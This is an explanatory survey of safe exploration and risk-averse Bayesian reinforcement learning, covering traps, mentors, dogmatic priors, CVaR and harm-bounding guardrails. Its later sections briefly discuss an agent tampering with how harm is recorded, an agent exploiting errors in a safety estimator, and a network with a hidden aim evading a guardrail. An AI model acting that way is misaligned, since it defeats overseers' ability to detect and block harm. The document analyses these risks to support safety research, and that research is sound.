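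An agent whose value is guaranteed to approach the best achievable in every computable environment must try everything over and over. Suppose it has jumped off a certain wall nine times and never does so again, although it keeps returning to the wall. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the tenth jump, then give the highest possible reward at every step. Because the agent never makes that jump, it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second, it could get the maximum rewards by jumping but never does, so its value never approaches the best achievable. This contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must jump a tenth time, and by the same reasoning an eleventh. The proof works for any computable course of action, of any length, from any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

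Some courses of action can destroy the agent. If one of them has at least a 1% chance of doing so on each try, the agent has at most a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 tries, and that chance approaches zero as the tries continue. The agent can escape eventual destruction only if it stops having recurring opportunities to destroy itself with any fixed positive probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, and they prove that with probability 1 the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

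The argument has several assumptions, and they are not equally important:

- **No heaven.** The real environment must not offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could safely stop exploring. This matters little in practice. Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far, including one based on posterior sampling, try everything even when the assumption fails.
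- **Every computable environment.** A world that changes its rules at the tenth jump is strange, and an agent that assumes a fixed MDP can ignore it. But the lever requires only two ordinary environments. An agent that never pulls it will earn 1 per step forever in the world where it could have earned 2, so an agent guaranteed to become optimal in both worlds has to pull. The larger class is needed only to make the agent repeat its experiments.
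- **Incapacitation.** This term covers some harmless cases. If the agent lives in a room with nothing dangerous in it, destruction is inaccessible from the start. Cohen and colleagues accept that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability to be in that position.
- **Unlimited time.** The theorem describes what happens eventually and gives no rate, so it does not say whether a machine that runs for ten years is in much danger.

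Asymptotic optimality is still a poor goal for an agent that can be destroyed, because it requires dangerous experiments and does not account for the harm they cause.

The theorem does not apply to Bayes-optimal agents because they are generally not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues show how such an agent can stop exploring. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to this step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values scaled so that a constant reward of 1/2 is worth 0.5, trying the second action at the start and then settling on the better one is worth 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts to pay at step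 150, the agent earns only half of the available reward from then on.

Cohen and colleagues consider this behavior reasonable in a dangerous world. But it is only as good as the agent's probabilities, and few agents can compute a Bayes-optimal plan. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to explore near traps.

### Keeping a way home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) limits the agent to exploration that preserves its chance of returning. The user chooses a safety level δ, such as 0.98. An exploration policy is acceptable if an agent recalled at a random time could return home with probability at least δ under its current belief.

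This definition requires a return policy that the agent can rely on, not just a way back in each possible environment. If the route home leads through one of two passages and the agent doesn't know which, it can be sure that a return policy exists but have none that it can rely on. The agent also can't check safety with the mean model. Suppose a slope is equally likely to be always climbable or never climbable. In the mean model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 99.9%. The true probability is 50%, however often the agent tries.

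Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check quickly. It plans on the mean model but subtracts a penalty for every transition the agent is unsure of. For a slope that is climbable with probability 0.8, the penalty is 0.32 per attempt and the estimated chance of return is 0.6. The algorithm therefore estimates the chance of failure at 40% instead of 20%. It first finds the best return policy under this estimate, then finds the exploration policy with the largest bonuses that satisfies the condition.

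They tested it on a simulated rover, using height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it might not be able to get back up after a steep descent. The table shows how much each setting reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of the rover's map in 15,000 steps, and how long each step took to plan.

| Safety level | Reduction in map uncertainty | Planning time per step |
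|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety constraint learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that checked safety with the mean model, at a level of 0.98, did no better. Caution therefore helped exploration here, but too much caution limited it. The rover learned far more when it accepted a 30% risk of not returning than when it accepted a 2% risk.

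The method depends on learning about a place before going there, which the rover could do by measuring heights from a distance. An agent with an independent Dirichlet prior for each state and action would learn nothing about a slope until it was on the slope, so planning more carefully would not help.

Requiring a way back can also rule out valuable actions and permit harmful ones. If a winning lever ended the job for good, a rule that required a way back to the job would forbid pulling it even at q = 0.99, but the same rule would allow a round trip through a harmful state. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore requires both safe states and a way back, using a prior that assumes nearby terrain is similar. On Martian terrain, its method explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach. Without the return requirement,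 the method quickly reached a state with no safe path onward.

### Asking before a risky step

A person who already knows the dangers can teach the agent what it can't safely find out for itself. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can, at each step, either act or let an advisor act and watch what it does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose the best long-run action with at least some small probability, but it need not be an expert.

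The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the advisor would behave in it. It uses posterior sampling to propose an action, then checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action can't lead into a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. It also drops hypotheses whose probability has become very small.

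With the permanent lever, the agent still draws the "good lever" model 5% of the time. But the advisor would never pull a bad lever, so the agent delegates to the advisor instead of pulling it. If the lever is bad, the advisor keeps working and the agent loses nothing. Suppose the advisor would pull a good lever 20% of the time. After ten delegations without a pull, the probability that the lever is good drops from 5% to 0.6%, so the agent has learned about the lever without anyone pulling it.

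Kosoy proves that regret grows only as the 3/4 power of the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), and the number of delegations as its 1/4 power. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these powers are 1,000 and 10, but they are multiplied by other factors, which are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who takes the best action 10% of the time, the regret bound is weaker than the trivial bound until the horizon reaches about 28 million steps, even if its unspecified constant is only 1. The result shows that an agent can learn in a world with traps, but not that it can learn quickly.

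In 2020 Cohen and colleagues proposed Mentee, an agent that explores only by deferring to a mentor. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. When it does not defer, it maximizes expected reward under its belief. In the limit, the probability of deferring goes to zero and Mentee earns at least as much reward as its mentor. This guarantee holds in any computable environment, not just in a finite list of MDPs, but only for an idealized agent with a full Bayesian belief.

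Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps and collected more reward on average than the mentor did, while three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. The mentor protects Mentee only on exploratory steps, however, and Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee could walk into a trap while exploiting if it generalizes badly from what it has seen.

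Plaut and colleagues close part of this gap with a rule that uses no prior. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studied how an agent can avoid disaster by asking a mentor for help, but not how it can also earn reward. The newer method addresses both. Before taking an action, the agent measures how far the current state is from the nearest earlier state in which the mentor chose that action. If the distance is too large, the agent asks for help and does what the mentor does. The proof assumes that an action the mentor would take in one state is nearly as good in a similar one.

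The agent's regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Both therefore become negligible per step as T grows, even if the agent never sees the same state twice. With many dimensions, however, this happens far too slowly. Ignoring constants, in a million steps the agent would ask on about 3% of them if n = 1 and on 53% if n = 10. The method also needs a perfect way to recognize unfamiliar states, which Plaut and colleagues acknowledge is an unsolved problem.

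### Declining to act

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can choose to do nothing. At each step the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs. Following the policy can earn at most 1, but the possible losses have no limit. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what the policy would have earned.

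Caution is provably necessary in some cases and insufficient in others. If the average distance of inputs from the familiar case is infinite, an agent that always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have infinite expected regret from that step alone. But if every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero, because the agent can't find out whether acting is good without risking a huge loss.

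Between these cases, their algorithm acts only on inputs within a certain distance of the familiar one, and stops acting in regions where the evidence shows that acting does harm. It relies on a known limit to how fast rewards can change with distance, which caps the possible loss from acting on a slightly unfamiliar input. For inputs drawn repeatedly from a fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero, though the bound again gets exponentially worse with the number of dimensions. The method also needs abstaining to always be safe, which is true for a program that can decline to give a diagnosis but not for a car in traffic.

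### Requirements in temporal logic

The most recent approach puts the requirement into the agent's objective. In September 2026, Hau and Abate combined a Bayes-adaptive MDP with linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In one of their tasks, the agent must reach goal 1, then goal 2, and never enter an unsafe area.

A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine whose state records progress toward satisfying the formula. The modified BAMCP adds this state to each hyperstate. Some automaton states are dead ends from which the agent can no longer satisfy the formula. When the tree search enters one, it stops and gives that future a value of 0. Violating the formula is therefore a trap, and the Bayes-adaptive plan accounts for its risk as it would for any other trap.

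Suppose the worker with the lever must always earn at least 1 per step. Staying at the job meets this requirement with certainty, so an agent that maximizes the probability of meeting it won't pull the permanent lever at any q below 1, whereas an agent that maximizes reward pulls it at q = 0.6. However, the designer has to know in advance what to forbid and specify which states the search should treat as unsafe.

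On the slippery grid, the trained agent completed the task with the unsafe area 99.4% of the time, compared with 96.8% for a model-free method, and needed 75 training episodes instead of 125. But it broke the rule often while it was learning, with an average of 21.5 violations in the first 40 episodes. Hau and Abate then added a check before each real step. If the learned model predicts too high a chance that the chosen action will lead straight to an unsafe state, the agent takes the search's second choice instead. This reduced the violations by 13%, to 18.7, a difference of about one standard deviation. After ten episodes the check had made no difference, with 8.2 violations compared with 8.1, presumably because the agent did not yet know where its moves would lead. The check also covers only one step ahead, and the agent takes the second choice without testing it.

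In these experiments, a violation ends the episode, and the agent restarts with everything it has learned. A machine that cannot restart would be unable to continue after its first violation.

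## Wrong priors and rare bad outcomes

A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes its average total reward under its own belief. That belief may be wrong, and the average can be high even when there is a small chance of disaster. Better planning can't fix either problem, because a Bayes-optimal agent already plans perfectly.

### A prior that prevents learning

Suppose an agent chooses at every step between a sure reward of 0.55 and the unknown action, with a discount factor of 0.95. Its prior on the action's success rate θ is Beta(1, 20), as if it had started with a uniform prior and seen 19 failures, so it expects a success rate of 1/21, or 0.048. Taking the sure reward forever is worth 11. Trying the unknown action once earns 0.048 on average. Even if that try revealed θ exactly, the later steps would add only about 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, because under the prior, the chance that θ is above 0.55 is about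 one in 8.6 million. Trying the action is therefore worth at most about 10.50, which is less than 11, so the agent never tries it.

If the true rate is 0.9, the agent collects 11 when it could have collected 18. The prior does not rule out 0.9, and about 31 tries at that rate would raise the mean of the belief above 0.55. But more data can correct a bad prior only if the agent's policy produces that data. This agent always takes the sure action, which reveals nothing about θ, so its belief is still Beta(1, 20) after a million steps.

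The agent also cannot notice the problem, because it expects 0.55 at every step and gets 0.55. An agent that acts on the mean model can get stuck in the same way, but in that case the cause is the planning.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that even a prior that gives every computable environment a positive probability can lock an agent into almost any behavior. They studied AIXI, Hutter's idealized Bayesian agent, whose prior favors environments that short programs can compute. Program length depends on the programming language. The choice of language can matter a great deal for an agent that acts, although in pure prediction a different language adds only a limited number of errors.

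The construction starts from any computable policy π, such as "always take the sure payment". It adds an environment that behaves as the agent would otherwise expect while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from π. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the original prior a weight of ε/(1 + ε). If values are scaled so that the maximum is 1, departing from π has a value of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as the agent expects π to have a value greater than ε, following π is the only optimal choice.

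For ε = 0.1, the punishing environment has a weight of 10/11, and departing from π is worth at most 0.091. While the agent follows π, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so their weights never change and the agent never learns whether the threat is real. A much weaker threat is enough when the agent has a sure 0.55 available. If it is more than 45% sure that trying anything else means 0 forever, the alternative is worth less than 0.55, even if it otherwise gives a reward of 1 at every step.

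Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It can keep an agent on any bandit arm, or in any loop of an MDP, that gives some reward. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, it can keep the agent following a rule that gets one bit in three right, when random guessing would get half. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to more classes of environments by pairing each environment with a version of it that punishes the agent.

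MDPs where the agent can always get back to every state are an exception. In these, a Bayes-optimal agent approaches the best possible value if it looks further and further ahead as time passes. A constant discount factor of 0.95 keeps the horizon at about 20 steps, so the exception does not cover the example with Beta(1, 20).

Someone might choose an ordinary prior like Beta(1, 20) in good faith, though one could object that nobody would choose a prior based on a rigged programming language. Leike and Hutter agree that such languages are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the rigged language can imitate the original with few extra bits does not help much, because for ε = 0.1 it needs only four.

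### When the true model has prior probability zero

Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so it can never raise one from zero. If the true model is missing from the agent's list, the agent can at best find the closest substitute. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that with independent observations from a fixed distribution, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the lowest relative entropy to the truth, which are those that give the data the highest probability in the long run.

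The closest candidate can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose θ is really 0.4, the agent's list contains only 0.1 and 0.6, and the agent can observe the unknown action without giving up any reward before it chooses. After 40 successes in 100 observations, the odds favor 0.6 by about ten billion to one. The agent then gives up a sure 0.55 for an action that earns 0.4 on average, and it keeps doing so because more data only make it more certain that θ is not 0.1.

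This result does not carry over directly to an agent that chooses its own actions, because those actions determine which data it sees. The candidate that fits best may therefore depend on the agent's policy.

Small errors are less of a worry. Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, bound the reward a planner loses by using estimated transition distributions when the error in each is limited. They assume a policy computed in advance, so their bounds apply to an agent that has stopped learning.

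### Broader priors and forced exploration

One remedy for a wrong prior is a hierarchical prior, which treats the prior itself as uncertain. For example, it might put 99% weight on Beta(1, 20) and 1% on the uniform distribution. An agent with this mixture learns quickly from data. Three successes in a row raise the weight on the uniform distribution from 1% to 82% and the expected success rate to 0.68, compared with 0.17 under Beta(1, 20) alone.

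However, the mixture does not make the agent try. Even if one try revealed θ, trying would be worth at most 10.52, which is less than 11. By the same calculation, the uniform part needs a weight of at least 21% before a first try can be worthwhile. Hierarchical priors help more when the agent faces many similar unknowns. In the infinite-grid test of BAMCP, the agent with swapped priors started with the same mistake in every new row and column. With a hierarchical prior, it could have learned from earlier rows and columns.

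The other remedy is to make the agent explore even when exploring is not optimal under its belief. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding an exploration component such as Thompson sampling to AIXI. This helps in the long run, but it can take a very long time. For example, with a Beta(1, 20) belief, Thompson sampling draws a value above 0.55 about once in 8.6 million steps.

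Forcing the agent to try the unknown action on a random 1% of steps works much faster. If the action's true rate is 0.9, the agent would collect the necessary 31 tries in about 3,100 steps. If the prior was right and the action is nearly worthless, the forced tries lower the agent's average reward by about 0.005 per step, or 1%.

Forced exploration does much more harm where mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent with added exploration whose average performance approaches the optimum whatever its prior. To achieve this, BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The added exploration keeps a wrong prior from steering the agent away from good actions, but it also makes the agent take actions it is right to avoid.

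### What an average leaves out

Now suppose the belief is right. A plan is worth 12 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise, for a mean of 10.4, and the alternative is worth 10 for certain. A Bayes-optimal agent takes the plan and accepts a 5% chance of losing 20.

That is not a mistake if −20 correctly measures how bad the outcome is. A designer who thinks it is worse can lower the number, and below −28 the agent takes the sure 10. This is the main argument for keeping the average. But someone has to assign a value to every disaster in advance, and the decision is also sensitive to the probability. With the disaster valued at −20, the plan is better only if the chance of disaster is below 6.25%.

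Probabilities of rare events are hard to learn. If the agent starts from a uniform prior and sees 19 runs without a disaster, its belief about the disaster rate is again Beta(1, 20). The mean is 4.8%, so the plan looks worth 10.48. But under the same belief, the rate has a 27.5% chance of being above 6.25%, which would make the plan the worse choice.

### Worst cases, percentiles and tails

Alternatives to the average are nearly as old as the field. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) treats unknown transition probabilities both as a Bayesian problem and as a game. In the max-min version, the planner chooses the policy with the best value under the least favorable probabilities. The max-max version assumes the most favorable ones. The Bayesian value lies between the max-min and max-max values, so Satia and Lave used these as lower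 and upper bounds in a search for the Bayesian solution.

If the disaster rate is between 1% and 10%, the plan's expected value is between 8.8 and 11.68. A max-min planner judges the plan by its worst case, 8.8, and takes the sure 10 instead. The planner's choices depend on the range of rates it considers. If any rate were possible, the worst case would be −20, and the planner would reject almost every plan.

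Extending this to many steps requires an assumption called "rectangularity", a kind of independence between the unknown probabilities. *Robust Dynamic Programming* shows that the Bellman recursion carries over to worst-case planning under this assumption. The worst case may then combine a high slip probability in one state with a low one in another, even if the designer knows that the two are equal. The paper calls the assumption particularly troublesome when the problem has no final step, although the effects are not serious if the planner considers only policies that stay the same over time.

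A percentile criterion is less extreme because it ignores the very worst models. Under a Beta(1, 20) belief about the disaster rate, the rate has a 10% chance of exceeding 10.9%, so the plan's expected value is at least 8.52 with probability 90%. A planner that maximizes this 90% lower bound takes the sure 10.

A percentile taken over outcomes instead of models can miss the disaster completely. The value at risk, VaR_α, is the lowest outcome z for which the chance of getting z or less is at least α. For the plan with a known 5% risk, VaR at α = 0.1 is 12, and it would still be 12 if the loss were −20,000.

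Conditional value at risk (CVaR) corrects this by averaging over the whole of the worst fraction α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫ VaR_u(Z) du, where the integral runs from 0 to α.

At α = 0.1, the disaster makes up half of the worst tenth of outcomes and the ordinary result makes up the other half, so the plan's CVaR is (−20 + 12)/2 = −4.

| Criterion | Risky plan | Sure payment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (CVaR at α = 1) | 10.4 | 10 |
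| VaR at α = 0.1 | 12 | 10 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 4 | 10 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | −4 | 10 |
| Worst outcome | −20 | 10 |

An agent that maximizes CVaR rejects the plan at every α below 0.8. The designer can use α to choose a criterion between the average and the worst case, but the theory does not determine which α is right.

### Risk-averse planning over hyperstates

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies conditional value at risk (CVaR) to the total reward in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. A low total can result from an unfavorable environment, bad luck or both, and this criterion accounts for all three cases. Most earlier methods addressed either uncertainty about the environment or randomness within it, but not both.

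CVaR can also be written as a game, in which it equals the lowest average that an adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. At α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the plan's risk of disaster from 5% to 50%, which again gives −4. Rigter and colleagues prove that in a Bayes-adaptive MDP the adversary can make bad models more probable in the prior and bad transitions more probable within each model, as long as the product of these factors along any history is at most 1/α. At α = 0.1, an adversary that doubles the probability of a bad model can therefore make the bad transitions along any history, taken together, at most five times as likely.

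CVaR therefore offers some protection against a wrong prior. At α = 0.1, the agent allows for the possibility that a dangerous model with a prior probability of 1% should have a probability of 10%. It gets no protection against a model with a prior probability of zero, because ten times zero is still zero. CVaR also protects only against priors that are too optimistic. If the agent wrongly believes an action is nearly worthless, CVaR makes it even less willing to try that action.

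Their algorithm, RA-BAMCP, extends BAMCP's tree search with moves for the adversary. Each hyperstate also includes the adversary's remaining budget, represented by a number y that starts at α. If y is 0.1 and the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state by 5, y rises to 0.5, and the adversary can later multiply by at most 2. The adversary has a continuous range of moves, so the algorithm adds them to the tree gradually, using the results so far to choose promising ones.

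One test was a betting game in which the agent started with 10 units of money and made six bets of up to 10 units each. The chance of winning was unknown, with a prior of Beta(10/11, 1/11). The other test was a drive across a city with four types of road and unknown travel times. Each score comes from 2,000 runs.

| Test and method | CVaR at α = 0.03 | CVaR at α = 0.2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting: BAMCP | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |
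| Betting: RA-BAMCP, α = 0.2 | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Betting: RA-BAMCP, α = 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Driving: BAMCP | 5.56 | 21.46 | 50.16 |
| Driving: RA-BAMCP, α = 0.2 | 18.91 | 27.76 | 38.33 |
| Driving: RA-BAMCP, α = 0.03 | 23.51 | 25.41 | 29.56 |

The method improved the bad outcomes, but at its most cautious setting it reduced the average reward by 41% in the driving test and hardly bet at all in the betting game. The gain in the betting game at α = 0.2 is about 3, with a standard error of about 1 on each score, so it is less certain than the gains in driving.

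A risk-averse planner that used the mean model scored 0.00 in the betting game at α = 0.03. The mean model treats bets as independent, each with a 1/11 chance of losing, so six losses in a row would happen once in 1.8 million games. Under the actual belief they happen in 1.9% of games, because an agent that loses once is probably in a world where it will keep losing.

Rigter and colleagues drew every test environment from the agent's prior, so the tests don't measure how well their method works when the prior is wrong. Their method can't use BAMCP's root sampling, because the adversary's options at a node depend on the transition probabilities there. It has to compute a posterior at every node, which rules out complicated priors.

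*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR only to the posterior over transition probabilities. The resulting error in the estimated values shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations, so the agent becomes less cautious as it learns. Once it knew that the plan's risk was exactly 5%, it would take the plan. This is an advantage only if the designer is worried about the agent's ignorance of the risk rather than about the disaster itself.

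### Pessimism about plausible models

These criteria still need a reward that is low when the disaster happens. Nobody can list every outcome that an advanced AI system should avoid in a complicated world. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) propose an agent that avoids disasters its designers have not described.

The agent has a countable set of models of the world, whose predictions may depend on the whole history. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. Then it follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Suppose one model has a posterior probability of 95% and another, which predicts disaster, has the remaining 5%. With β = 0.9, the agent ignores the second model, but with β = 0.99 it plans for the disaster too. Because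 pessimism discourages exploration, the agent sometimes lets a mentor act, as in the methods for avoiding traps.

Cohen and Hutter prove two kinds of results. On performance, the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. On safety, let E be any event that a program of limited complexity can recognize. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most

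(1 − β)/w(E),

where w(E) is the prior weight of a particular model, the true world's "twin". The twin is identical to the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterward.

The proof uses the same device as the dogmatic prior, but here the groundless fear of the unfamiliar that made AIXI useless keeps the agent safe. Until E happens, the twin predicts everything as well as the true model does, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level and β is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Any policy that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another policy or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

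The theorem assumes that the true world has positive prior probability, that the set of models includes the twin and that actual rewards never fall below some positive level. It also has practical limits:

- **Extreme pessimism.** If the twin has a prior weight of one in a million, reducing the risk to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter answer that a long period under the mentor's control could first raise the weight of the true model. But the twin's weight relative to the true model would stay the same, because no data without E can tell them apart.
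- **Novelty.** The agent avoids harmless or useful new events as readily as harmful ones. Conversely, a disaster that has already happened once is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem does not prevent a second.
- **Limited performance.** In a toy example with a mentor who flips a coin between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. For general environments, Cohen and Hutter prove only that it matches the mentor, and only in the limit.

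### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues separate the safety check from the agent. Their guardrail blocks any proposed action whose risk of harm is too high. The true risk is unknown because the true theory of the world is unknown, so they use the posterior to derive upper bounds on the risk.

"Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?" considers independent observations from a fixed distribution. It selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and the probability of harm it predicts. The paper proves that, after enough data, the true probability of harm is at most what this theory predicts. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

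When observations are not independent because an agent's actions affect what comes next, the guardrail considers theories in order of posterior probability. It keeps a theory on its list if the theory's posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is on the list at every step. This is again because the true theory's posterior probability seldom falls below δ times its prior. While the true theory is on the list, the highest harm probability given by any listed theory is an upper bound on the true harm probability.

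Suppose four theories have posterior probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01 and predict harm with probabilities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.9. With α = 0.05, the list contains the first three, so the bound is 0.2. The average over all four is 0.03. A guardrail with a limit of 0.1 would block the action if it used the bound and allow it if it used the average. However, the guarantee is weak, because if the true theory had a prior probability of 1/4, this α would give just under 80% confidence.

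Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit with ten arms that "explodes" when a reward exceeds a threshold, so the best arms are also the most dangerous. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits, which gives 1,024 theories with equal prior probabilities. Being 95% sure of the bound requires an α below 0.00005. In 10,000 runs, guardrails with α close to zero rejected almost every action, which prevented deaths but left the agent with little reward. With moderate values of α, they performed slightly better than a guardrail that used the posterior average in some cases and slightly worse in others.

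With large values of α, the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for actions that were not very dangerous. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk. Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is 93%.

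The guardrail also needs data about harm, and an agent might interfere with how people record it. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" make the same predictions until the recording fails. With a small enough α, both remain on the guardrail's list of theories until then, so the guardrail could block the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

### The posterior that nobody can compute

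All these guarantees assume exact posterior probabilities. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only when the set of models is very simple. In the exploding bandit, a program can check all 1,024 theories, but each additional bit doubles the number, and 100 bits would give about 10³⁰.

Sampling is the usual way around this, but it suits these theorems badly because they depend on improbable theories, which a sample is most likely to miss. With 1,000 draws from the posterior, a theory with a probability of 0.0005 fails to appear 61% of the time. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating their list of theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. They suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior, but acknowledge that such networks make errors that an agent could learn to exploit.

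*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design intended to make safety depend less on accuracy. The design, called "Scientist AI", is a network trained to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The training data distinguish established facts from things people have said. The designers never reward the network for the effects of its predictions, a condition they call consequence invariance. LawZero, the organization developing the system, compares the system to a scientist who explains the world without trying to change it. A separate guardrail uses the network's predictions of harm to decide whether to release an answer.

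The safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous network, meaning one that would carry too high a risk of harm even behind the guardrail. At every step of training, this chance is at most

C × R.

The paper groups all possible networks by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

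The paper answers the computational objection by arguing that ordinary approximation errors do not push the network toward any goal. To cause serious harm, the network would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and random errors should rarely produce that pattern. This argument is plausible for the kind of danger the theorem covers, a network with a hidden aim. But the paper argues that R and C are small without measuring either, and it sets requirements for the system's main parts without building them.

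It also excludes harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The theorem's definition of risk and the training target both use the posterior, so a network that matched the target perfectly would count as safe even if the posterior assigned almost no probability to a real hazard.
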